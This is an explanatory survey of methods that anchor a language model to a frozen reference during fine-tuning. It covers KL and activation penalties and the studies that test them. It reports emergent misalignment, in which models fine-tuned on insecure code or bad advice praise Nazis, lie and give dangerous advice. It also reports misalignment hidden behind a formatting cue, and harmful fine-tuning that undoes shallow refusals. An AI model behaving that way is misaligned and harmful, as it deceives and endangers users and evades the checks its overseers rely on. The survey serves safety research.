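# Anchoring internal representations during safety fine-tuning to limit unintended change

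## What else changes when a language model is fine-tuned, and how is it measured?

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, usually to give it a skill, a manner of answering or a rule of conduct that it lacked. The training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine all of its behaviour, so a change made for one purpose can have other effects. Collateral drift is any unintended change that fine-tuning causes in the model's behaviour or internals. Engineers can limit it by anchoring, which means keeping a frozen copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, called the reference model, and penalising or blocking movement away from that copy in some respect. Methods differ in whether they constrain the text the model is likely to produce or the representations it computes while producing it.

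### Training and the inside of a model

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the standard training loss, cross-entropy, as the sum over all positions of $-\log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the token that actually follows. A position adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this total.

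Pretraining applies this loss to a vast body of general text, while supervised fine-tuning applies it to chosen examples of good answers. Lambert shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B gave the name and then continued with fragments of web pages. The fine-tuned model Tülu 3 405B answered in two sentences and stopped.

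Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its best-known form is direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced with a simple cross-entropy loss. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that this comparison builds a pull towards the reference model into the loss itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from a second model that predicts human preferences or from an automatic check, such as checking a mathematical result.

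Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer takes as input and adds to. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this step as $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$. The vector after layer $\ell$ is the previous vector plus an attention term, which draws on other tokens, and a feed-forward term, which transforms the token's own vector. The model converts the final vector into next-token probabilities. The intermediate vectors are its hidden activations, which are what people usually mean by a model's internal representations.

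Many experiments on collateral drift use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of retraining every weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method, which cut the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds, so the layer computes $Wx + BAx$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a full update has 16.8 million trainable parameters, while a LoRA update of rank 32 has about 262,000. *BaLoRA* (2026) notes that $B$ usually starts at zero, so the model starts training as an exact copy of the reference model, and that engineers can merge the product into $W$ afterwards. Before the merge, switching off the added product restores the reference model, so researchers can compare the two models without keeping a second copy in memory.

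### Two trade-offs and three harms

The literature often conflates two problems. One is that safety training can reduce a model's capabilities, as when a developer teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and it then translates or reasons worse than before. The other is that later training on something else can make a model less safe. For example, a model that already refuses harmful requests may refuse them less often after a customer trains it on medical questions or code.

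Anchoring has very different effects when a developer trains a model for safety and when a customer fine-tunes a model that is already safe. In safety training, the reference model is capable but not yet safe enough, so a penalty for moving away from it also hinders the change the developer wants. In customer fine-tuning, staying close to the reference model preserves its safety, but the penalty may interfere with the customer's task. Good results in one setting therefore don't show that a method works in the other.

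Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the new training data are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, and tested them on 330 harmful requests before and after. The share of answers given the highest harm rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

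Capability loss is a decline in general skills such as reading comprehension, reasoning or translation. Researchers call it an alignment tax when safety fine-tuning causes it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this tax as the model's score on a general test suite before safety training minus its score afterwards. An early example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of everyday inference (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation.

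Value drift is an unintended change in the preferences, traits or judgements a model expresses. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o fill in a 30-item questionnaire about morality while playing each of 100 characters. The model chose one of the two ends of the scale in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on ordinary secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. Costa and Vicente use the questionnaire to test how well a model sustains a character and do not interpret the answers as GPT-4o's own morality, so the result is related to value drift but is not a clear example of it. The effect also depends on the questionnaire. On one about personality, secure code barely changed the share of extreme answers (30% before, 27% after), though insecure code doubled it.

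Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on flawed or harmful examples from one limited task or subject. The behaviour extends to areas the training data didn't cover.

### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on programming requests in which the assistant always replied with insecure code. Nothing in the training text expressed ill will. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) stress in *Conditional misalignment* that the users had not asked for insecure code and that the answers carried no warning. According to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026), the data set held 6,000 examples, and its makers had removed comments and variable names that hinted at security.

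The researchers then asked the model about other things. It praised Nazis, lied about matters of fact and gave dangerous medical advice. On eight open-ended questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers picked those eight after the fact because they showed interesting behaviour, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. The 6% is the better guide to how far the change had spread.

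Two control groups narrow down the cause of the misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so programming data alone was not the cause. Models trained on conversations in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes did not become misaligned on the original tests either, which suggested that the misalignment came from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. This second result is now somewhat weaker evidence, because Dubiński and colleagues retested the educational data with GPT-4.1 and found significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts.

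Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently, across two training runs each, in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. But insecure code is a weak trigger, and other groups have since switched to bad advice. Kaczér and colleagues note that, with such data, researchers have induced the effect in models of half a billion parameters using a rank-1 LoRA update. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 168 unrelated prompts at rates of 26.8% after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after risky financial advice and 27.3% after advice on extreme sports. Harmless examples can also produce the effect. *Position* (2026) found a rate of 5.88% after training on odd but innocent aesthetic preferences.

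### What the tests count

Most of these percentages come from another language model acting as judge, which scores each answer from 0 to 100 on both alignment and coherence. Under a common rule, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that the coherence threshold keeps degenerate text from being counted as misaligned. However, a defence could then lower the misalignment rate by making the model's answers incoherent, so careful studies report incoherent answers separately.

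Papers that apply the same rule can still report different rates because they divide by different totals. *Position* divided its 54 misaligned answers by the 918 coherent ones, which gives 5.9%; dividing by all 1,200 answers would have given 4.5%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* divided by all answers. Papers also use different question sets. Kaczér and colleagues use Betley's eight questions in three formats each, while Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add 320 prompts about harm and 1,414 everyday questions, and draw 50 or 100 answers to each because a model's answers vary between draws. Rates from separate papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking methods, and comparisons within one paper, under one judge, are much stronger evidence.

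Measuring these changes also requires a control group, because fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model worse too. When Costa and Vicente trained Qwen3-235B on secure code, its mean alignment score fell from 93 to 82. Training on insecure code lowered it to 61, so about a third of that drop also occurred with secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore call a result emergent misalignment only when the insecure-code model does significantly worse than the secure-code model.

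A fine-tuned model can also appear aligned on the standard questions but give misaligned answers to other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers also instructed it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. The misalignment was tied to a cue that the usual test does not contain, and any of the defences in this field might in principle hide misalignment in the same way.

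The basic measure of refusal is the harmful-answer rate. Qi and colleagues wrote 30 requests for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit, had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5, and counted the fives. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect rate, so researchers also test for over-refusal. XSTest, which Sun and colleagues include among their safety benchmarks, contains harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process, which a good model answers.

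Researchers measure the other changes with capability benchmarks. Sun and colleagues use several, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and IFEval (whether a model obeys precise instructions). Scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence of safety. When Costa and Vicente trained models from four families on insecure code, alignment fell sharply in all four, but none showed a detectable decline on MMLU. Their sample of 228 questions could have missed a small decline.

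### Testing the intended task

A model that learns nothing from fine-tuning will pass all of these tests, because its capabilities, refusals and values don't change. Researchers evaluating a method therefore also have to test whether the model still learns what it is being trained to do.

Kaczér and colleagues test in two ways whether a safety method also prevents legitimate learning. First, they train models on harmless tasks that require new behaviour, including arithmetic in which the operators have swapped meanings. A KL penalty, which grows as the model's next-token probabilities depart from the reference model's, stopped the model from learning the altered arithmetic at all. Second, they measure in-domain misalignment, the flawed behaviour that the narrow data teach directly, such as insecure code in reply to a coding request. They want this measure to stay high because it stands in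 for any unusual behaviour a customer might legitimately train. A method that suppresses it along with the broad misalignment may simply be suppressing learning.

Training a model less offers some protection against emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and found seven runs that ended in emergent misalignment. In five of them, an earlier copy had acquired at least 90% of the insecure-coding skill without showing significant misalignment. In the other two, the last copy without significant misalignment had acquired only 75% and 87% of the skill. Stopping early can therefore reduce task performance, but it doesn't require access to the model's internals. An elaborate penalty should give better protection than early stopping at equal task performance before its particular design gets credit.

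### Where a constraint can act

Kaczér and colleagues test penalties on outputs, penalties on activations, and a method that steers the model during training along a single feature, a direction in activation space that corresponds to a recognisable trait. Sun and colleagues instead constrain the weight update. Penalties on outputs or activations also require choosing anchor data, the examples on which the penalty compares the model being trained with the reference model.

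| Place of the constraint | What it restricts | Typical method | What remains free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Next-token probabilities | KL penalty | The internals, as long as the probabilities on the anchor data stay close |
| Activations | Hidden activations at some or all layers | Activation penalty, which grows with the distance from the reference model's vectors | The weights, as long as those vectors stay close on the anchor data |
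| Chosen features | A few directions in activation space, such as one that governs refusal | Holding or steering the model along those directions | Activity in all other directions |
| Weight updates | The direction or rank of the change to the weights | Orthogonal update, which removes the component that would affect protected behaviour; LoRA | Any behaviour that the permitted updates can reach |

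## How does a penalty on output probabilities hold a model in place?

The usual way to anchor a model's outputs is a KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If $P$ and $Q$ are two models' next-token probabilities at the same position in a text, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

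where $v$ runs over all tokens. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Kaczér and colleagues write the full training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy on the task's examples, $\theta$ and $\theta_0$ are the weights of the model being trained and the reference model, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's coefficient, which can stay fixed or decay during training.

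Suppose a model can only refuse a harmful request or comply with it. The reference model refuses with probability 0.95 and the trained model with probability 0.60. Then KL(trained‖reference) is $0.60\log(0.60/0.95) + 0.40\log(0.40/0.05)$, or about 0.556 nats. Only the compliance term is positive, because compliance has become eight times as likely. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty adds about 0.056 to the loss. By comparison, cross-entropy adds 0.69 for one token predicted with probability 0.5, so a small weight can't prevent a change that the task data strongly favour.

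The penalty requires the reference model's probabilities on the same text, so each training step includes a second forward pass. With LoRA, this pass doesn't require a separate copy of the model in memory, because the same model can run it with its adapter (the low-rank addition) switched off.

### The two directions of KL

Swapping the two distributions changes the result. In the example, KL(reference‖trained) is about 0.333 nats. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) studies distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. It uses the term forward KL for the version that averages over the teacher's probabilities and reverse KL for the version that averages over the student's. If the reference model is the teacher and the trained model is the student, forward KL is KL(reference‖trained) and reverse KL is KL(trained‖reference).

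Forward KL grows fastest when the trained model stops doing something the reference model often did, and reverse KL grows fastest when it starts doing something the reference model almost never did. Suppose the reference model refuses 99% of the time and the trained model 50%. Reverse KL is then 1.61 nats and forward KL is 0.64. If instead the reference model splits its probability evenly between two good answers and the trained model gives one of them 99%, forward KL is 1.61 nats and reverse KL is 0.64. On this arithmetic alone, reverse KL penalises new harmful behaviour more heavily, but it may be harder to train with. When Piskorz and colleagues used KL as the entire training objective, accuracy on the target tasks was 71–73% in every forward-KL configuration. With reverse KL it ranged from 35% to 72%, depending heavily on the learning rate (the size of each weight update).

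### The choice of anchor data

The text used to compute the KL term matters more than the term's direction. Kaczér and colleagues compute it on the task data, so the penalty directly opposes the task. With forward KL, this is the same as training on a weighted average of the task's answer and the reference model's output distribution. Suppose an example teaches compliance where the reference model refuses with probability 0.95. The combined loss is lowest at a refusal probability of $0.95\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.09 for $\lambda = 0.1$, 0.48 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.86 for $\lambda = 10$. No positive $\lambda$ lets the model learn the example fully. This accounts for the failure that Kaczér and colleagues observed with altered arithmetic, where the reference model assigned low probability to every correct answer under the new rules.

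The alternative is to apply cross-entropy to the task data and the KL term to separate anchor data. The penalty then leaves the task alone and protects behaviour elsewhere, but it acts only on what the anchor data cover. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, put a bound on the protection. If a model learns one task and then another, its expected reward on the earlier task can change by at most

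$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\text{KL}}}$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\bar{D}_{\text{KL}}$ the average forward KL per token. The average has to run over the earlier task's prompts, with answers from the earlier model. KL on the new task's data offers no such guarantee unless the two tasks resemble each other.

Even with the right data, the guarantee is weak. For answers of up to 200 tokens and a reward between 0 and 1, an average KL of 0.01 nats per token raises the bound to 1, which allows any change in reward. A KL penalty on well-chosen anchor data may still work in practice, but experiments have to show that it does.

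Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five reasoning tasks in turn. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several sampled answers to a prompt against one another. Adding a KL penalty on the current task's data lowered average accuracy measured just after training on each task from 59.3% to 58.7%, but raised average accuracy on all five tasks at the end of training from 48.5% to 52.2%. But across the three model sizes they tested, the penalty consistently slowed learning and did not consistently improve the final result.

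### Keeping misalignment narrow

Separate anchor data can change how a model generalises from harmful training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) used a KL penalty to make a model harmful in only one subject, to find out why models usually become harmful in all of them. The design and figures below come from the research update that preceded the paper, Soligo and Turner's *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*.

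The researchers fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Without a penalty, it gave bad advice to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not remove the general misalignment while preserving the bad medical advice. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. To bring the general rate to 0%, they had to cut the bad advice to a twelfth of the data, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

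For the anchor data, GPT-4o turned each medical example (a question with a correct and an incorrect answer) into a similarly structured one from another field, such as finance. Training minimised both cross-entropy on the bad medical advice and KL from the original chat model on a mixture of the correct and incorrect answers from other fields. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Kaczér and colleagues instead computed KL on the harmful training data and found that the penalty suppressed the narrow behaviour along with the broad one. The choice of anchor data would be expected to produce this difference, but it may not explain all of it, because the two groups also used different models and penalty weights.

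At lower penalty weights, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but became broadly misaligned when Soligo and Turner multiplied the fine-tuned parameters by a larger factor. These models had learned broad misalignment too weakly for it to show in their answers. At higher penalty weights, the same scaling produced no broad misalignment, and the researchers used only those models to compare narrow and broad solutions.

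The researchers compared the broad and narrow solutions using three kinds of trainable addition at layer 24: a single vector added to the activations, a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA. For each, they measured the loss on the bad medical advice while scaling the addition up and down. The broad solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one even when each was at its best scale, and it usually did so with a smaller addition. When they mixed in random noise at right angles to the learned parameters, the narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level. When they continued training the narrow models without the KL term, both the vector and the LoRA versions reverted to broad misalignment.

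It is still unclear why being harmful everywhere should fit medical data better than being harmful only in medicine. In the discussion under the update, a member of the team suggested that a narrow model needs an internal test for whether a question is medical. If that test occasionally fails, the model gives a very low probability to the bad advice in the training data, which cross-entropy penalises heavily. A commenter objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could lean towards treating doubtful cases as medical. Another proposed that a change of personality is easier to learn than a conditional rule. The team had not yet tested its explanation.

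The reversion is the most important result for anchoring. The pull towards broad misalignment was outweighed only while the penalty was part of the loss, so a provider would have to keep the penalty on in every later round of training on similar data. The experiment does not show that a narrow model would revert during harmless training, because the later training used the same bad medical advice.

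### Constraining the first tokens

An average over many tokens can hide a large change at one of them. If the 0.556 nats of the refusal example fall on the first token of a 200-token answer and nothing else changes, the average is 0.003 nats per token, although the model now refuses 35 percentage points less often. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training works largely through the opening words of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but to 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot".

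Those opening words are also the first to change. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples, its divergence from the original was greatest at the first few tokens, and the harmful-answer rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. They therefore designed a loss with a separate strength $\beta_t$ for each token position $t$. In effect, it multiplies the usual cross-entropy gradient at that position by

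$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the fraction compares the two models' probabilities for the training token $y_t$. The multiplier starts at 1. With $\beta_t = 2$, it falls to 0.24 once the token has become 2.7 times as likely as in the reference model, and to 0.04 at 7.4 times. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, it is still 0.90 at that point. An ordinary KL penalty can pull a model back, but this multiplier is never negative and can only slow the model down. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, because the multiplier has no effect until the model has moved.

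The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. "Obedience data" are examples that teach the model to call itself absolutely obedient. The first three columns of figures show harmful-answer rates. The last shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, after the model was trained on such problems.

| Training method | Harmful examples | Obedience data | Dialogue summaries | GSM8K accuracy |
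|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.9% | 79.5% | 23.4% | 41.7% |
| Standard, gradual start | 89.4% | 44.8% | 3.8% | 41.6% |
| First tokens constrained, abrupt start | 29.1% | 69.6% | 23.1% | 37.2% |
| First tokens constrained, gradual start | 4.6% | 8.1% | 3.2% | 37.4% |
| All tokens constrained at $\beta = 2$ | 0.5% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

The constraint clearly works against deliberately harmful data, but it has to be concentrated on the first tokens to be usable. Applying it at full strength to every token makes models slightly safer but leaves them hardly able to learn mathematics. With harmless data, a gentler start to training may matter more. In the table, ten initial steps at a reduced learning rate removed almost all of the damage from the summarisation data without any constraint, while the constraint without those steps removed almost none. A customer with ordinary data may therefore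 get most of the benefit by changing the learning rate. The constraint may also not prevent misaligned advice in the middle of a long answer, since such advice need not change the first five tokens. The experiments measured only whether the models answered harmful requests.

### Training on the model's own answers

A model can stay close to its reference without any penalty if it trains on its own answers. This is called on-policy training, and it is the norm in reinforcement learning but not in supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with many different settings for both methods. Their reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and had no KL term. As accuracy on the new task rose, those models lost almost nothing on six unrelated benchmarks, whereas supervised models that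 made the same gains got worse on them.

Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.4, correct answer B with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Training it only on the correct answers it produces moves it towards A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, a reverse KL of 0.69 nats from the starting model. Training it on a supervised data set that always uses B would make it equally accurate, but with a reverse KL of 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct solution with the lowest reverse KL from the starting model.

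Researchers tested what predicts forgetting by training a small image classifier on both digits and clothing, then fine-tuning it only to tell odd digits from even. Forward KL, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about clothing, and reverse KL explained 93%. Distances between hidden activations explained 52–55%, and changes in the weights explained 34–58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%. Supervised training also caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the labels that minimised KL, so the final distribution mattered more than the training method.

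This is limited evidence for monitoring outputs instead of activations. The comparison with activations used a three-layer classifier and two simple distance measures, and constraining a quantity may work poorly even if that quantity predicts forgetting well.

Other studies have found a looser link between KL and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), a concurrent study of language models, reports a correlation of 0.52, which accounts for 27% of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one data set and often a negative one on another, but calculated each correlation from only six models. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two training methods moved a model almost equally far by a measure other than KL, but the model retained 83% of its earlier performance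 with one method and 95% with the other.

Piskorz and colleagues challenge the role of on-policy data. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter ones, using text from either the teacher or the student. At the lower of two learning rates, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times as high, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and the source of the text made little difference. This contradicts Shenfeld and colleagues less than it appears to, because they would expect similar forgetting from models that end at similar distributions, and both kinds of student were learning to match the same teacher. But the result shows that a comparison between training methods means little unless the researchers also vary the learning rate.

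Models trained with reinforcement learning also forget. In the five-task sequence of Luo and colleagues, GRPO without a KL penalty fell from 59.3% just after each task to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. Supervised fine-tuning fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning therefore still forgot less, but its advantage was smaller than the one Shenfeld and colleagues reported.

These studies measured skills and knowledge, not refusals. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested models on five sets of harmful prompts after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, and report that safety held steady or improved. They also prove that safety cannot change if, among a model's possible answers to a prompt, success at the task is statistically independent of safety. The proof treats each prompt separately, but in a real network all prompts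 share the same weights, so training on mathematics could affect the answer to a harmful request. The supervised models used for comparison came from other groups and had different training data, so the training method was not the only difference.

### A KL anchor in a commercial model

Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, combined several of these measures in a model for tool use. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, on a small set of synthetic task transcripts, with a KL term of weight 0.1 added to the loss. Because the team updated the model's own weights rather than a LoRA, they had to load a second, frozen copy as the reference, which takes about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per weight. They estimate the KL term from the target tokens alone. If $r$ is the reference model's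 probability for a token divided by the trained model's, the penalty is $r - 1 - \log r$, which is zero when the probability has not changed.

The rest of the training recipe also keeps the model close to its starting point. A student model wrote the transcripts from an outline of an expert's solution, so that the text would resemble its usual output. Training made a single pass over the data at a very low learning rate. In twelve development runs, the team compared KL weights of 0.1 and 0.02, but it paired the weaker penalty with higher learning rates, so the penalty's effect is hard to isolate.

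Du and colleagues expect the penalty to limit drift in refusals but say they have not verified this rigorously. They ran one relevant test, on FORTRESS, a benchmark of 500 expert-written harmful prompts, each with a harmless twin. Without a system message (standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation), Palmyra x6 scored 55.4 out of 100 for safety, against 58.4 for GLM-5.2, and was just as likely to answer the harmless prompts. Adding the system message raised the safety score to 67.0, but that gain did not come from the anchor.

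Refusals therefore largely survived the recipe as a whole. Du and colleagues give no FORTRESS score for a model trained without the KL term, and there is reason to doubt that the term contributed much to preserving refusals, because it applied only to transcripts of tool use and the team's filter had rejected any attempt in which the model refused the task.

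## How does a penalty on hidden activations work, and how does it differ?

A KL penalty compares the probabilities that two models end up with, whereas an activation penalty compares the vectors they compute on the way. The trained model and the reference model process the same text, and the loss grows with the distance between their hidden activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{x \in A}\,\sum_{\ell \in S}\,\sum_{t}\, \lVert h_{\ell,t}(x;\theta) - h_{\ell,t}(x;\theta_0) \rVert^2$$

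Here $A$ is the anchor data, $S$ is a set of layers, $t$ runs over the tokens of $x$, and $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual-stream vector for token $t$ after layer $\ell$. The squared double bars denote squared distance, the sum of squared coordinate differences. As with KL, computing the reference vectors requires a second forward pass, but Kaczér and colleagues rate the overhead of both penalties as negligible.

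### What to compare

A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers computes 131,072 numbers per token, so most implementations compare only a sample of layers. Kaczér and colleagues take every fifth layer, at every token. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) constrain only the last layer's vector at the last token of a harmful request, just before the model begins its answer.

The choice of which layers to penalize matters most when training can also change the layers above them. If the penalty keeps the activations at layer 20 fixed while training alters layers 21 to 32, the same activations can lead to a different answer. If the upper layers are frozen, matching the original activations at layer 20 exactly for every token guarantees the same output on that text.

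Choosing anchor data involves the same trade-off as with a KL penalty, and Kaczér and colleagues again use the new task's own training examples. A developer who wants a model to process a manipulative prompt as it would a plain one can also use the distance between activations as the training objective.

### Origins in image models

The version that researchers now test on language models comes from computer vision. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues named it LDIFS, for $\ell_2$ distance in feature space, in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023). They worked mainly with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, and fine-tuned it on each of ten image-classification tasks, such as classifying satellite photographs (EuroSAT) and house numbers (SVHN).

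To measure what the model had forgotten, they froze it and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's vectors as input, on each of the other data sets. If the probe was less accurate after fine-tuning, the model no longer separated those classes as well. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with two anchors, LDIFS and a penalty on the squared distance between old and new weights. The table shows runs in which the researchers first fitted the final classifier to the new task. Each cell gives the accuracy on the new task, in percent, then the average change on the other data sets, in percentage points.

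| New task | No penalty | Weight penalty | Activation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 98.87 / −3.75 | 98.20 / −0.85 | 98.22 / +1.32 |
| SVHN | 97.50 / −8.73 | 96.54 / −2.11 | 96.95 / −0.29 |
| ImageNet | 82.12 / −0.87 | 80.78 / −0.10 | 82.21 / +0.35 |
| Mean of all ten tasks | 91.55 / −2.59 | 90.69 / +0.29 | 91.66 / +0.86 |

Either penalty removes the average loss on other data sets. The activation penalty outperforms the weight penalty by 0.6 points on those data sets and by about one point on the new task, so its main benefit may be that it interferes less with learning the new task.

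Mukhoti and colleagues preferred activations to weights because very different weights can compute nearly the same thing. For example, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next one's changes the weights a lot but can leave the output unchanged. But it also doubles the activations in between, so the same reasoning is also a case for anchoring outputs rather than activations. They would presumably reply that a model's knowledge is stored in its internal representations and is worth protecting even where the current task doesn't use it.

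Two details of the experiment support that reply. The researchers computed the penalty only on the new task's images, yet activations also stayed close to their original values on other data sets. When they applied the penalty only to the last layer's vectors, the method worked much less well, apparently because earlier layers also held relevant information and could still change.

They also compared LDIFS with output matching in an early experiment. They trained CLIP on house numbers, then on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects and animals), then on aerial scenes, and tested it on six other data sets. Learning without Forgetting, an older method that matches outputs, lost 4.2 points on average, while LDIFS gained 0.1. These results probably exaggerate the advantage of matching activations in language models. A classifier of house numbers has ten outputs, whereas a language model has one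 for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so matching outputs constrains a language model far more. The measure of forgetting also favors LDIFS, because it relies on a linear probe, whose input is the kind of vector that LDIFS holds in place.

The experiment is now useful mainly as background on where the method came from and why people expected it to work. It involved no refusals, harmful training data or text generation, and Mukhoti and colleagues left language models to later work. They also warned that the penalty preserves any bias or bad behaviour in the reference model along with its knowledge.

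### How activation distance relates to KL

The two penalties are easiest to compare at the last step of the computation, because that step is simple. As Lu and colleagues set out, a token's score is the dot product of the final hidden state $h$ and a fixed vector $w_v$ that belongs to the token, one row of the output matrix. (In most models, $h$ is the last residual-stream vector after a final rescaling.) The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities $p_v$. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the final state by a small amount $\delta$ and leaves the output matrix alone. The score of token $v$ changes by $w_v \cdot \delta$, and to second order

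$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{v \sim p}(w_v \cdot \delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta, \qquad F = \sum_v p_v\,(w_v - \bar{w})(w_v - \bar{w})^{\top}$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average of the token vectors, weighted by probability. KL is thus half the variance of the score changes across tokens, and for small shifts forward and reverse KL agree. The activation penalty at the same point is simply $\delta^{\top}\delta$. Both are squared distances, but KL weights each direction by its effect on the probabilities, while the activation penalty weights all directions equally.

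In a model with two tokens, whose output rows are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, a final state at $(0, 0)$ gives both tokens probability 0.5.

- If training moves the state to $(0, 1)$, neither score changes. The squared distance is 1 and the KL is 0.
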